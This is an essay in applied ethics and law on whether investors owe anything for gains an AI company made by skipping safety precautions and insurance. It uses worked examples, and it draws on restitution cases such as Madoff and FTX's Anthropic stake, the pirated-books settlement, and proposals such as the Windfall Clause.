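Most people who worry about AI want companies to take more care and to be able to pay for any harm they do, rather than a complete ban. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, defends a similar position on other useful but dangerous activities. In one example, ten million people live under flight paths and never fly, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of injury from falling airplane parts. On average ten of them will get hurt. One of the injured is Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses an arm. Few people would ban flying to save Jeb's arm, but Endörfer argues that we may permit it only if people like Jeb receive compensation for what they actually suffer, and that paying everyone under the flight path a tiny sum in advance for the risk wouldn't be enough.

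If Endörfer is right, an airline that couldn't compensate Jeb would be doing something wrong on every flight, including flights from which nothing falls. An AI company that can't pay for the accidents it might cause would be in the same position. Its shareholders' gain from this wrong would be roughly the money the company saved by not taking proper precautions and not arranging to pay for the remaining risk.

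Helen's company, for example, is worth about $100 billion and has a billion shares. Suppose it is about to release a system that has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The $2 billion safeguard would reduce the chance to 1 in 500, and full insurance against the remaining risk, priced at the expected loss, would then cost $1 billion.

| Average cost | If the company buys the safeguard and insurance | If it buys neither |
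|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | $2 billion | $0 |
| Insurance | $1 billion | $0 |
| Damages from the company's own funds | $0 | $1 billion |
| Total for the company | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| Damage that nobody pays for | $0 | $4 billion |

After an accident, the company could pay only $100 billion of the $500 billion in damages before it went bankrupt. A 1 in 100 chance of losing $100 billion costs its shareholders $1 billion on average, and the same chance of bearing the other $400 billion costs the public $4 billion on average. By going without the safeguard and the insurance, the company saves $2 billion, or $2 a share. If the release then goes well, investors stop worrying about the damages, and the share price may rise by another dollar.

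The table also shows why a company might skip a safeguard that is worth its price. The safeguard costs $2 billion and reduces the average damage from $5 billion to $1 billion. But without insurance, it reduces the company's own expected bill only from $1 billion to $200 million. Friedman calls this AI's judgment-proof problem. A company can't lose more than it has, so it has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond that point, and the victims bear the rest.

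This comparison also helps answer the objection that Helen can't owe anything if no accident happens. An insurer keeps its premium in a year without fires because it still carried the risk. The public carried most of this company's risk and received no premium. This fits well with Bazargan-Forward's idea that a wrongdoer forces the victim to perform a service, since the company made the public its insurer without asking. If the unpaid premium is owed at all, it is owed for carrying the risk, whether or not an accident happens.

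A company could reply that it hasn't avoided paying damages if the law doesn't require it to pay any. Weil, a law professor, explains why American law often doesn't. To win a negligence case, victims generally have to show that the company neglected an established precaution that would have prevented their injury. Courts rarely ask whether the activity itself was too dangerous. After a road accident, for example, they ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether he needed such a heavy car. An AI company that has run all the usual tests may therefore owe nothing, even if its engineers knew the tests weren't good enough.

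Weil wants courts to treat advanced AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, where people must pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. That still wouldn't cover a disaster too large for any company to pay for, so Weil would add punitive damages when a system does a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. Suppose an AI system could cause a pandemic as costly as COVID-19, which cost the United States about $16 trillion by an estimate Friedman cites. If there were a thousand near misses for every such pandemic, a court would have to charge about $16 billion for each near miss to cover the danger. If there were only ten, it would have to charge $1.6 trillion for each, about what Anthropic was worth when it listed. Weil accepts that the method works badly if near misses are rare.

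Friedman would make the rest of the industry pay whatever the responsible company can't. After an accident at Helen's company, its rivals would share the unpaid $400 billion in proportion to how risky they were. A rival that accounted for a quarter of the rivals' combined risk would owe $100 billion. Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from a company's computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. The scheme assigns costs by risk rather than benefit, though revenue partly measures benefit too.

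Many victims would live in other countries and may find it hard to prove their case or collect damages. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, therefore considers strict liability and pooled compensation funds that work across borders, but doubts that rival governments will easily agree on them. Until they do, a company can save money because the people it endangers live abroad.

Weil, Friedman and Tran mainly ask what the law should be, and none of them argues that shareholders already owe these sums. Avoided costs measure wrongful gain only if the company should have paid them. Endörfer's argument supports the assumption that it should have, but someone who thinks companies may leave the public to bear such risks will reject that assumption.

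The measure is too lenient if the company should not have released the system at all. No insurance policy would have made the taxi driver's jump acceptable. If Helen's company should have waited two years, the wrongful gain includes everything it earned by not waiting and any lead it won over its rivals. Weil allows that the responsible course may sometimes be to hold a model back until better safeguards exist.

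For the largest dangers, the two ways of measuring the gain give nearly the same result. If we value each human life at only $1 million, fair insurance against a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction would cost $800 billion. Against a 2% chance, it would cost $160 trillion, which is more than the world produces in a year. No company could pay that and still make a profit, so the whole gain from taking such a risk would be tainted. But if the real chance is one in a billion, the premium would be $8 million, and the tainted part of anyone's shares would be negligible.

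### Gains and dangers that almost everyone shares

Customers gain from careless development too. Weil expects them to pay part of the cost of stricter liability through higher prices, so they presumably pay less without it. If Helen's company passed on half of its $2 billion saving to 100 million customers, each gained $10 and, on the beneficiary pays principle, might owe that amount. Collecting such small sums one by one would be pointless, and charging the company would have much the same effect, because the company would raise its prices.

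Some users gain far more than $10. Suppose an AI system designed a drug that saved a patient's life, and a more careful company would have finished the drug six months too late for her. She gained more from the company's haste than any shareholder did, and it would be monstrous to bill her for it. Goodin and Barry could say that she has an overwhelming plea in mitigation, because she can't give up the gain without dying. An investor, by contrast, can sell her shares. That difference explains why we would ask more of the investor, but anyone who relies on it must concede that the size of the gain is a poor guide to what a person owes.

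Endörfer's example is simple because the people who fly and the people under the flight path are different groups. With AI, nearly everyone who gains is also in danger. But a farmer who owns no shares and has never used a chatbot faces the same chance of extinction as an investor with a $7 billion stake.

Investors' own exposure to the risk should reduce what they owe, but usually by very little. If the world's eight billion people share equally the $4 billion of risk that Helen's company leaves with the public, each bears 50 cents of it. If Helen owns 1,000 shares, she gained $2,000 and bore 50 cents of the risk. Someone with a quarter of a share gained 50 cents and breaks even. A nurse whose pension fund holds less than that for her has lost more in safety than she has gained in money, so she isn't really a beneficiary.

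Large investors can be in the nurse's position too. In *Financing Our Final Hour*, Kemp, Belfield and colleagues (2024) study the reasons campaigners give investors for avoiding companies that add to global dangers. One is that "it is wrong to profit from harm". Another is self-interest, because a very large pension fund owns a little of almost everything and so loses money when one of its companies damages the rest of the economy. Kemp and colleagues also think such institutions have a duty not to put their members at undue risk.

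Suppose a fund owns 0.1% of Helen's company and 0.1% of everything an accident might destroy. It gains $2 million when the company skips the safeguard and the insurance, and loses $4 million on average from uncompensated damage. Under the net-benefit cap, it would owe nothing, because careless development makes it poorer on average. Its accounts will show the gain this year, but they will show the loss only if the accident happens.

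## What courts take back from people who gained from another's wrong

Ben did nothing wrong when he accepted $1,000 that his uncle had stolen from Vera, but most courts would make him give it back. Judges have long taken gains from innocent people, and they have had to settle details that philosophers can leave open, such as what happens when the money is already spent. Their rules are good evidence of how well a duty on innocent beneficiaries works in practice, but weaker evidence of what people morally owe, since a court may let someone keep a gain only because taking it would be slow or expensive.

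### Gifts, purchases and money already spent

Vera's simplest claim against Ben is for unjust enrichment. She has to show that he gained at her expense and that the law recognizes a reason for calling the gain unjust, such as her never having agreed to part with the money. She doesn't have to show that he was at fault.

Ben may have a defense called change of position, which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted in *Lipkin Gorman v Karpnale* (1991). Norman Cass, a partner in a London law firm, had stolen money from its client account and gambled with it at the Playboy Club, which suspected nothing. According to LawTeacher's *Lipkin Gorman v Karpnale*, the club argued that it had given Cass chips for the money. The judges held that the chips were only a way of placing bets, so the club had given nothing of value for the money. But the club had paid Cass whenever he won,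 so making it return everything he had staked would have been unjust. It had to repay only his net loss of £154,695.

If Ben suspected nothing and spent $300 of the stolen money on a weekend away that he would not otherwise have taken, he would similarly owe only $700. Barry and Wiens reach much the same result in their vacation example.

English courts have separate rules for trusts, in which a trustee looks after property for a beneficiary. Suppose a trustee wrongly gives a painting from the trust to a friend. *Claims Against Third-Party Recipients of Trust Property* (2017) explains that the beneficiary has two possible claims. She can recover the painting, or whatever the friend got in exchange for it, even if he is innocent or bankrupt, and change of position is no defense. If he has sold the painting and spent the money, she can only sue him for "knowing receipt", which requires showing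 that he knew enough about the breach of trust. An innocent friend who has spent the proceeds therefore usually owes nothing. Some English judges would let her sue him for unjust enrichment, but the article opposes this, partly because the trustee is already liable for the loss.

Even someone who knows about the wrong may be able to keep the gain. Maan Al-Sanea held shares in five Saudi companies on trust for Saad Investments, and transferred them to a bank to pay off debts. The UK Supreme Court (2023) dismissed Saad's claim against the bank. Cooley's *UK Supreme Court Confirms Requirements for Claims in ‘Knowing Receipt’* explains that such a claim fails once the claimant has lost its interest in the property, even if the recipient knew about the breach of trust. Saad had lost its interest under Saudi law when the shares changed hands. Pasternak would presumably judge a knowing recipient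 more harshly than the innocent friend with the painting, yet the friend has to give up his gain and the bank doesn't. In cases like these, courts protect ownership, and they care who benefited mainly because it helps them trace the property.

People who pay for stolen property can lose it too. In England and America a thief can't pass on ownership that he doesn't have, so an innocent person who pays $6,000 for a car stolen from John normally has to return it and try to get the $6,000 back from the seller. But someone who accepts cash as payment or buys listed shares, without knowing of anyone else's claim to them, generally keeps them, because few people would trade if they had to investigate every previous owner.

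American regulators can also pursue "relief defendants", people who hold the proceeds of someone else's fraud but are not accused of wrongdoing themselves. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Haydée Yolanda Sanchez-Diaz Monge* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit considered the case of a woman whose former husband had bought her a $134,500 BMW with money the SEC said came from securities fraud. A lower court had ordered her to pay $169,804, including interest. The appeals court held that the SEC had to show both that she had received ill-gotten funds and that she had no legitimate claim to them. She owed nothing because the car was part of an agreement under which she took sole custody of their son. If it had been a gift, she would have had no legitimate claim.

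She didn't have to prove that raising the boy was worth $134,500. She only had to have given something of more than nominal value, and the judges used paying $5 for a new Rolls-Royce as an example of too little. If she had bought the BMW from him for $50,000, she could probably have kept it, along with an $84,500 gain that the beneficiary pays principle would count as tainted. The same reasoning would protect nearly every AI investor, because investors pay for their shares. Employees who receive shares as part of their pay have given their work in exchange.

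### Victims who receive more than they lost

Courts are often stricter with the wrongdoers themselves. The SEC won disgorgement orders worth more than $6 billion in fiscal 2024 and almost $11 billion the next year, according to Insurance Journal's *Supreme Court Bolsters SEC's Power to Recoup Illegal Gains* (2026). The main limits come from *Liu v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2020), as summarized by SCOTUSblog. The Supreme Court held 8 to 1 that the SEC could seek disgorgement if the award did not exceed the wrongdoer's net profits and was for the victims. Congress then explicitly authorized the SEC to seek disgorgement.

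Ongkaruck Sripetch carried out frauds involving at least 20 companies with very cheap shares. In some of them, he acquired shares, promoted them to other people and sold when the price rose. When the SEC sought more than $4.1 million from him, he objected that it had no evidence of any investor losing money. In *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the SEC didn't need such evidence, because people can be victims if someone has violated their legally protected interests, even if they are no poorer.

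The Court relied on a line of older cases, including one from Kentucky in 1936. A man opened a cave to tourists, but about a third of it lay under his neighbor's land. The neighbor had no way into the cave and lost nothing from the tours, but still received a third of the profits.

The justices left open whether the SEC may take a gain when it can't feasibly pass the money on to investors, though Goodin and Barry would say it should.

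Weinrib (2000), in *Restitutionary Damages as Corrective Justice*, asks why someone like the neighbor should get the money. Perhaps nobody should profit from trespassing, and taking the profits may discourage other trespassers. These are reasons to take the money from the man who ran the tours, but they would apply equally if the court gave it to a hospital. They don't explain why it should go to a neighbor who lost nothing, so the award looks like a windfall.

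Weinrib answers that owning something includes the right to whatever can be made from it. The man who ran the tours was selling tickets to his neighbor's part of the cave, so those profits came from an opportunity that belonged to the neighbor. Other gains result from a wrong but don't come from anything the victim owns. Suppose a truck driver speeds past your house, nearly hits you and earns a $500 bonus for arriving early. He wouldn't have got the bonus without endangering you, but the chance to earn it was never yours. On Weinrib's view, you could claim compensation for any injury but not the $500.

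This gives writers a better claim to AI companies' gains than people who have only been put at risk. The right to copy a book belongs to the copyright holder, so a company that copies it unlawfully has taken someone else's opportunity to make money. The public is more like the person the truck nearly hit. Someone who thinks an AI company has used the public as its unpaid insurer could reply that people had a right to charge for that service. Even then, the public could claim only the unpaid premium, not the rest of the profits.

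Courts may also let someone keep a gain that came mainly from the market. *Equitable Allowances or Restitutionary Measures for Dishonest Assistance and Knowing Receipt* (Whayman, 2017) describes a businessman, Nikitin, who hired ships through a corrupt relationship with one of the shipping company's managers. He couldn't have got the ships without the corruption. Rates rose sharply before he hired the ships out again, and he made about $109 million. In 2014 the English Court of Appeal let him keep the money because it thought that the rising market had effectively caused the profit and that the company had chosen to avoid the risk he took. Whayman thinks this was too generous, given that the court's own reason for taking such gains was to deter people from helping with corruption. On the court's reasoning, an innocent investor whose shares rose because of general enthusiasm for AI has an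 even stronger case for keeping the profit than Nikitin had.

### Madoff's winners and losers

The best-known attempt to recover profits from innocent investors followed the collapse of Bernard Madoff's firm in December 2008. Madoff told customers he was investing their money, but he used their deposits to pay other customers who made withdrawals. In *A Message from SIPA Trustee Irving H. Picard*, the lawyer in charge of recovering the money puts the fraud at about $20 billion.

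Many customers had taken out more than they paid in, and believed that the extra was investment profit. Picard ignored the profits on their statements, which were fictitious, and compared each customer's deposits with her withdrawals. A federal appeals court approved this method in 2011. It would treat three customers who each paid in $1 million as follows:

| Customer | Paid in | Took out | Balance on last statement | Result |
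|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $2,500,000 | Can claim $800,000 |
| Boris | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,200,000 | Can claim nothing and owes nothing |
| Carla | $1,000,000 | $1,600,000 | $900,000 | Can claim nothing and may owe up to $600,000 |

Carla can keep the first million she withdrew because the firm owed her that much. She gave nothing for the other $600,000, which was other customers' money.

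But she may not have to return all of it. American bankruptcy law protects many old payments by brokerage firms, and in 2014 the same appeals court held that Picard could generally recover from innocent customers only what they had withdrawn in the firm's last two years. If Carla took out $250,000 of her profit in that period, she owes $250,000. She keeps the other $350,000, though it was just as much other people's money, because the law is meant to keep past transactions settled. Picard also dropped claims against some customers who showed that paying would cause them hardship.

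BakerHostetler's *17 Years of Groundbreaking Work* puts Picard's recoveries at more than $15.485 billion. Madoff Trustee's *Seventeenth Pro Rata Interim Distribution of Recovered Funds to Madoff Claims Holders* (2026) reports that customers have received nearly $15.38 billion, including advances from the Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which the brokerage industry funds. According to Business Wire, the corporation also pays the recovery costs, so the lawyers' fees don't come out of the customers' money.

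A separate Justice Department fund helped people who had invested with Madoff indirectly. Victims who claimed from it were to recover an average of 93.71% of their proven losses, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The Jewish Press (2024) reports that most of the money came from settlements with Madoff's bank, JPMorgan Chase, and the estate of Jeffry Picower, who had invested with Madoff. Picower's estate gave up $7.2 billion, divided between this fund and Picard's. Picard had accused Picower of knowing, or having good reason to know, about the fraud. Picower's widow denied the accusation. Not all of the money in the two funds, therefore, came from people who were clearly innocent.

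Still, courts did make innocent people hand over large sums. They could do so because all of Carla's profit came from other customers' deposits, and the firm's records showed how much each customer had paid in and taken out. An AI company that endangers the public doesn't move money from one account to another in this way.

### FTX's stake in Anthropic

Sam Bankman-Fried ran FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. That April, he had invested about $500 million in Anthropic. In a letter to the judge in *United States v. Samuel Bankman-Fried* (2023), prosecutors alleged that he had used money stolen from FTX's customers. Peter Easton, an accounting expert, testified that the money for this and other investments "must have come from customer funds", DL News reported. Prosecutors asked the judge to bar the defense from mentioning how much the Anthropic shares had risen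 in value, because someone who steals money and invests it well is still guilty of stealing it. The jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

Anthropic had received $500 million that belonged to other people. But it had given shares in return, which would normally protect it as long as it knew nothing about the theft, just as taking custody of her son protected the woman with the BMW. The managers of the bankrupt exchange also had little reason to pursue Anthropic, because they held the shares.

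When the managers proposed to sell the stake, about 7.8% of Anthropic, some FTX customers objected that nobody had settled who owned the proceeds. The judge approved the sale after the two sides reached a compromise, according to American Bankruptcy Institute's *FTX Gets Bankruptcy Court Approval to Sell Shares in AI Startup Anthropic*. The managers sold most of the shares in March 2024 for $884 million. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* reports that nearly $500 million of this came from a company with ties to the Abu Dhabi government. A second sale a few months later raised about $450 million. Together, the two sales brought in more than $1.3 billion for shares that had cost $500 million.

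The estate planned to use the proceeds to repay creditors, as Unchained reported, and most of those creditors were customers. Venture firms had put about $2 billion into FTX itself, and Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024) notes that they could receive money only if some was left over. The gain on the stolen money thus went mainly to the victims as a group, and no one had to work out whose deposits had paid for which shares. Goodin and Barry's common fund for the Harvard applicants would work the same way.

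Most customers were due about 118% of what their accounts had been worth on the day FTX went bankrupt. This was less generous than it sounds, because cryptocurrency prices had since risen. A customer whose one bitcoin was worth about $17,000 at the bankruptcy was due roughly $20,000 in 2024, when a bitcoin cost more than $60,000.

The buyers of the Anthropic shares did far better. The first sale valued the company at about $16.6 billion, according to an estimate quoted by Unchained, and the company was worth nearly a hundred times that when it went public. The buyers' gains are smaller because Anthropic has issued many new shares since 2024, but any who held on have still made many times their money. They don't owe any of this to FTX's customers, because they paid the market price and the money went to repay the victims. Anything they do owe would be because of what Anthropic itself has done.

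### The pirated books

In August 2024, a few months after FTX's last sale, three authors sued Anthropic for using pirated copies of their books. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies in 2021 and 2022. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. But he held that fair use did not excuse keeping a permanent library of pirated copies, and sent that claim to trial. Anthropic settled in September for $1.5 billion. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Rio Times, 2026) reports that the settlement received final approval in July 2026.

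The settlement covers about 480,000 books and pays roughly $3,000 a book before lawyers' fees. Authors often have to share this payment with their publishers. At trial, a jury could have awarded between $750 and $150,000 a book if it found that Anthropic had infringed copyright deliberately, for a total of $360 million to $72 billion.

It's hard to say whether $3,000 is more than an author lost. If she lost the sale of one copy, she lost a few dollars. The sum looks more reasonable if she lost a fee for the use of her book in training, since HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 a book in 2024 for a three-year license to train AI. But under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic could have bought a copy and trained on it without paying a licensing fee.

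No shareholder was a party to the case or had to pay anything directly. Shareholders lost only what the settlement took off the value of their shares, so people who had already sold lost nothing. The $1.5 billion settlement was about 0.8% of the $183 billion at which investors had just valued Anthropic, or about $8,000 on a $1 million stake.

Those people included the victims of FTX. If the pirated books had made Anthropic more valuable by 2024, part of the money that repaid FTX's customers came from a wrong to authors, and in principle the customers benefited from that wrong too. Yet hardly anyone would ask a person who had just recovered her stolen savings to pay for a company's piracy. Butt could say that such a customer owes nothing now that Anthropic has paid. Goodin and Barry would have to rely on a plea in mitigation.

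### Taking away the model

Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but kept the models it had trained. Developers often respond to complaints by filtering what a model produces or trying to make it forget particular works. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare this to a thief returning stolen property, which may reduce his punishment but doesn't undo the theft. They argue that the value of unlawfully obtained data survives in a model trained on it, so courts may have to take away the developer's gains and sometimes take action against the model itself.

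They assume that training on copyrighted work without permission is an infringement, which Alsup denied. Their argument is more convincing for the pirated copies, but even there the gain may be small, because Anthropic could have bought the books. At $15 each, seven million copies would have cost about $105 million, far less than the settlement. The gain was larger if piracy saved Anthropic months of work and gave it a lead over its rivals, but nobody knows how much that lead was worth.

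American regulators have already made companies delete models, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, required the photo storage company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models built from users' photos. In 2022 it required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete any models built with data collected from children without their parents' permission.

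Deleting a model is a rather crude way to take back a gain. If a company has already made $400 million from a model and expects to make another $600 million, deletion takes away only the expected $600 million, and the victims receive none of the money. Customers also lose a product they may find useful. Paying the victims will often be better. Deletion makes more sense when using the model would continue to violate people's rights, as it might with a facial recognition system.

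### Why claims usually stop at the company

The law treats a company as a separate person from its shareholders. Under limited liability, if the company can't pay its debts, shareholders lose the money they put into it but don't have to pay the rest. So someone injured by Helen's company can sue the company but not Helen. Courts sometimes make exceptions, such as when owners have used a company to commit fraud. Courts can also recover some dividends that a company paid while it couldn't pay its debts. As with gifts, the shareholders gave nothing in return for that money. This rule rarely affects AI investors, who get little of their money from dividends.

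There are good reasons for limited liability. Few people would buy a $100 share if it could cost them their house, and a nurse couldn't safely spread her savings over hundreds of companies. A bank that lends to a company knows it can't pursue the shareholders, and can charge more interest to cover the risk. But people a company injures usually had no chance to bargain with it. For this reason the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed in 1991 that shareholders cover such injuries in proportion to their holdings, without limit. California had a similar rule until 1931, which made shareholders personally liable for a proportionate part of their companies' debts.

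The case for limited liability is mostly about losses. It explains why Helen shouldn't have to pay $50,000 for an accident caused by a company she once owned a share in. But giving up the $2 she made when the company skipped a safeguard would not put her savings at risk, so the same argument doesn't explain why she should keep it. The net-benefit cap already gives her much of the protection that limited liability provides.

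Collecting gains from shareholders one by one would also be very expensive, because a court would have to find everyone who owned shares at the relevant time and decide how much of each person's profit came from the wrong. Suing the company is much cheaper. This is a good reason for courts to leave Helen alone, but she can look up what she paid for her share and what she sold it for, and she doesn't need a court order to give money away. The cost of collection is an even weaker excuse for a venture fund with $130 million of tainted gains, because recovering that much would easily justify a lawsuit.

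## What AI investors would owe: giving up gains, funding safety work, or compensation

Courts rarely ask investors for what they gained from a company's recklessness, so an investor who thinks she owes something has to work out how much and decide what to do with the money herself. She could give up the gain, fund AI safety work, or compensate people the company has harmed.

### One investor's sum

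Greta bought $10 million of shares in an AI company from a departing engineer, before anyone expected the company to skip precautions. The company received none of her money, so anything she owes comes from having benefited. This year she sold the shares for $100 million. An ordinary investment would have earned her $20 million over the same period, so $70 million of her $90 million gain is extra. She estimates that a quarter of the extra, $17.5 million, came from precautions the company skipped, and that there is a 40% chance that skipping them was wrong. If she discounts the sum for her doubt, as Goodin and Barry suggest for the graduate who suspects a bribe, she owes $7 million.

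The answer also depends on which view of benefiting is right. Suppose skipping the precautions made the company's shareholders $2 billion richer in total. The table shows what Greta would owe on each view if skipping them was certainly wrong. In the last column, an accident has left victims with $500 million in uncompensated losses after the company has paid all it can.

| View | Nobody has been hurt | Victims are $500 million short |
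|---|---|---|
| Beneficiaries owe victims compensation | $0 | About $4.4 million, if everyone who gained pays in proportion |
| The gain must be given up, whoever receives it | $17.5 million | $17.5 million |
| Choosing a gain makes a person owe more | No clear figure | Possibly more than $17.5 million |
| Beneficiaries must not sustain the harm | Pressing for reform, or a payment of no fixed size | Help with compensating the victims |
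| Benefiting alone creates no duty | $0 | $0 |

On Butt's view, Greta owes $4.4 million. The victims' $500 million is a quarter of what the shareholders gained, so she pays a quarter of her $17.5 million gain. If the other shareholders refuse to pay, she might owe up to the whole $17.5 million. Pasternak could ask for even more, because Greta kept her shares after she learned about the precautions and so chose at least part of her gain. A sceptic would say Greta owes only taxes and whatever aid any equally rich person should give.

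Her $7 million also changes a lot with her estimates:

| What changes | What she owes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $7 million |
| An ordinary investment would have earned $50 million | $4 million |
| She sold after the price had halved, for $50 million | $2 million |
| Skipped precautions explain a tenth of the extra | $2.8 million |
| Skipped precautions explain half of the extra | $14 million |
| The chance that skipping them was wrong is 10% | $1.75 million |
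| The chance that skipping them was wrong is 90% | $15.75 million |
| The company should not have built the system at all | $28 million |

If she uses the higher return on ordinary investments and the lowest estimates for the precautions and the chance of a wrong, she owes $400,000. With the original $70 million and the highest estimates for both, she owes $31.5 million. None of these estimates is absurd, but lower ones save her money, so it would be better to have someone who owns no AI shares make them.

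It isn't clear that Greta should subtract the $20 million. If the company's only wrong was skipping precautions, we should compare her with someone who invested in the same company but sold for $82.5 million because it had taken them. In that case, the ordinary investment only helps her guess how much of the price needs a special explanation. If the company should never have built the system, the ordinary investment is the right comparison, because she would have put her money elsewhere.

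Suppose she also lost $5 million on shares in a careful rival because the reckless company beat it to market. The same wrong caused both the gain and the loss, so she can subtract the loss. Her net gain is then $12.5 million, and she owes $5 million. But if she lost another $5 million on an AI company whose product never worked, she can't subtract it, because she would have lost that money anyway. Venture funds will want to subtract all their losses because they expect a few successes to pay for many failures, but most of those losses have nothing to do with the wrong.

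### Giving up the gain when everyone is in danger

If the company has endangered everyone, Greta's $7 million comes to less than a tenth of a cent per person. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, and Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, puts their value at about $74 billion in late November, but even that is only roughly $9 per person. Anyone who wants to compensate the people endangered therefore needs an institution that can act for them.

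Governments are the obvious choice, and they already collect part of the money. A 20% tax on Greta's $90 million would take $18 million, more than the $17.5 million she attributes to the skipped precautions. Any investor with the same profit would pay that tax, so it doesn't settle what she owes, but it does reduce what she has left to give up. The tax on the $17.5 million is $3.5 million, which leaves $14 million, or $5.6 million after her discount for doubt. On the beneficiary pays principle, the government has now gained from the wrong too and ought to use its $3.5 million to help the people in danger, though the American government answers to only about 4% of them.

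In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a different arrangement, the Windfall Clause. AI companies would make a binding promise to give away part of their profits if those profits became enormous, for instance more than 1% of the world's annual economic output. A company might agree because the promise costs it almost nothing unless it becomes extremely successful. The clause also applies whether or not anyone did wrong, so nobody has to work out which part of a gain came from wrongdoing.

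But investors can grow rich long before a company makes that kind of profit. One percent of world output is more than $1 trillion a year, while Anthropic made an operating loss in the quarter before it went public. The clause would have required nothing from the people who made billions on its shares.

In 2019 OpenAI capped its first backers' returns at a hundred times their investment and promised anything above that to its nonprofit. Its 2025 restructuring removed the cap and gave the nonprofit a stake instead. According to EconoTimes, that stake consisted of about $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares at the end of 2025. The old cap was so high that it would not have limited Greta's tenfold return, or even a return like the 46-fold one on Amazon's cheapest Anthropic notes.

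Anthropic's fund is tied to the company's value, not its profits. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the board may add another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. If the value rises from $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion, the added 2% is worth $30 billion, or 6% of the increase. This is like a 6% tax on shareholders' gains, except that the board can decide not to collect it. Canelakes reports that the first addition would come at about $124.50 a share, and the price got within $1.30 of that in early December.

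The fund still belongs to Anthropic, which had not disclosed who would oversee it or receive the money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). Shareholders bear the cost, as Weinberg's *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* points out about the company's giving in general. An investor who held shares before the fund existed now owns about 5% less of the company than she otherwise would. If the money eventually helps people the company has endangered, she could fairly subtract her part of it from what she owes. Someone who bought in the public offering could not, because the price she paid already allowed for the fund.

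Other proposals would spread the money more widely. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) report in *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* that OpenAI is also exploring ways to share profits. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has suggested basic income, sovereign wealth models and equity sharing in case AI causes unprecedented unemployment. A public fund of this kind could also accept money from investors like Greta. But it would be designed to address job losses, and AI can endanger people without taking their jobs.

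The most radical idea is an older one from the Asilomar principles, 23 guidelines for AI that include one saying the technology should benefit as many people as possible. In *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible*, Conn (2018) quotes the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene, who explains this principle as a message to whoever gets advanced AI first: "It's not yours." If that applied to shares, Greta would be holding other people's property and would owe far more than $7 million, even if the company had done nothing wrong. But Greene was talking about control of an extraordinarily powerful technology, and his point doesn't easily extend to profits on shares.

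### Paying for safety work

Greta could instead spend the $7 million on safety work. Goodin and Barry suggest something similar for surplus gains, which Harvard could use to prevent further bribery. Safety work also partly solves the problem of whom to pay, since a lower risk of catastrophe benefits everyone in danger, including people in countries whose governments will never tax her.

Funding safety work may benefit Greta too. If she had kept her $100 million of shares, and her $7 million paid for research that made the company's products more reliable and raised the share price by 3%, she would get $3 million back. Anthropic, for example, says it keeps its safety research inside the company because such work has "both a public benefit component and for-profit value". It has also pledged $150 million to a program that places early-career workers at nonprofits to help them use AI. This is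 useful to the nonprofits and may also win Anthropic some customers. Investors can reduce the problem by selling their shares before giving, or by paying for research that every developer can use. If Greta keeps her shares and they rise because of her gift, she can give up the increase as well.

An investor who funds safety work to settle her debt would also be deciding how her creditors get paid. If Ben owes Vera $1,500, he can't decide to buy her a piano instead. People endangered by AI might prefer stricter laws or slower development, while an investor may favor research that lets development continue. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, took part in it. Both have also been among the largest private funders of AI safety work. They probably know more about the field than most officials who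 might otherwise spend the money. Even so, this gives people with a stake in one AI company a large say in which research on AI risk gets done. If the money is a debt, it would be better for investors to give it to an independent body and have no say in how it is spent.

A donor usually gets thanks and a tax deduction, even if she owes the money. At a rate of 35%, deducting a $7 million gift would save Greta $2.45 million, which other taxpayers, who are among the people she owes, would have to make up. She could also pay the debt with money she would have given away anyway. If she gives $7 million to hospitals every year and this year gives it to safety research instead, she is no poorer than usual, and the hospitals lose the $7 million.

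These objections concern who controls and profits from safety work. They don't answer the best argument for funding it, which is that only prevention helps against a catastrophe that kills everyone. Nobody would be left to compensate afterward, and dividing $7 million among everyone alive now would give each person a fraction of a cent, too little to help anyone. But if the same money lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by even one in a billion, it would save eight lives on average. It is hard to know whether a given project would do that, and some safety research may speed up dangerous work by making AI systems easier to sell. Still, most people in danger would probably prefer the reduction in risk to the money.

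The argument is weaker as a reason for making injured people wait, because people who are owed money normally decide for themselves whether to wait for it. This is so even though an investor could pay them in five years with interest, while a catastrophe can't be prevented after it has happened. If Greta owes $2 million to people hurt by the company and they won't wait, only the remaining $5 million is available for prevention.

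Shareholders would do better to press the company to pay for the precautions it skipped than to pay for them themselves. Paying for them would make people safer, but it would also teach the company that it can skip precautions and let donors buy them.

### Compensation now, and money set aside for later

Compensation works best for harm that has already happened to identifiable people, such as an author whose book a company copied or a patient hurt by a faulty system. Their losses help determine the amount, and they can spend the money as they like.

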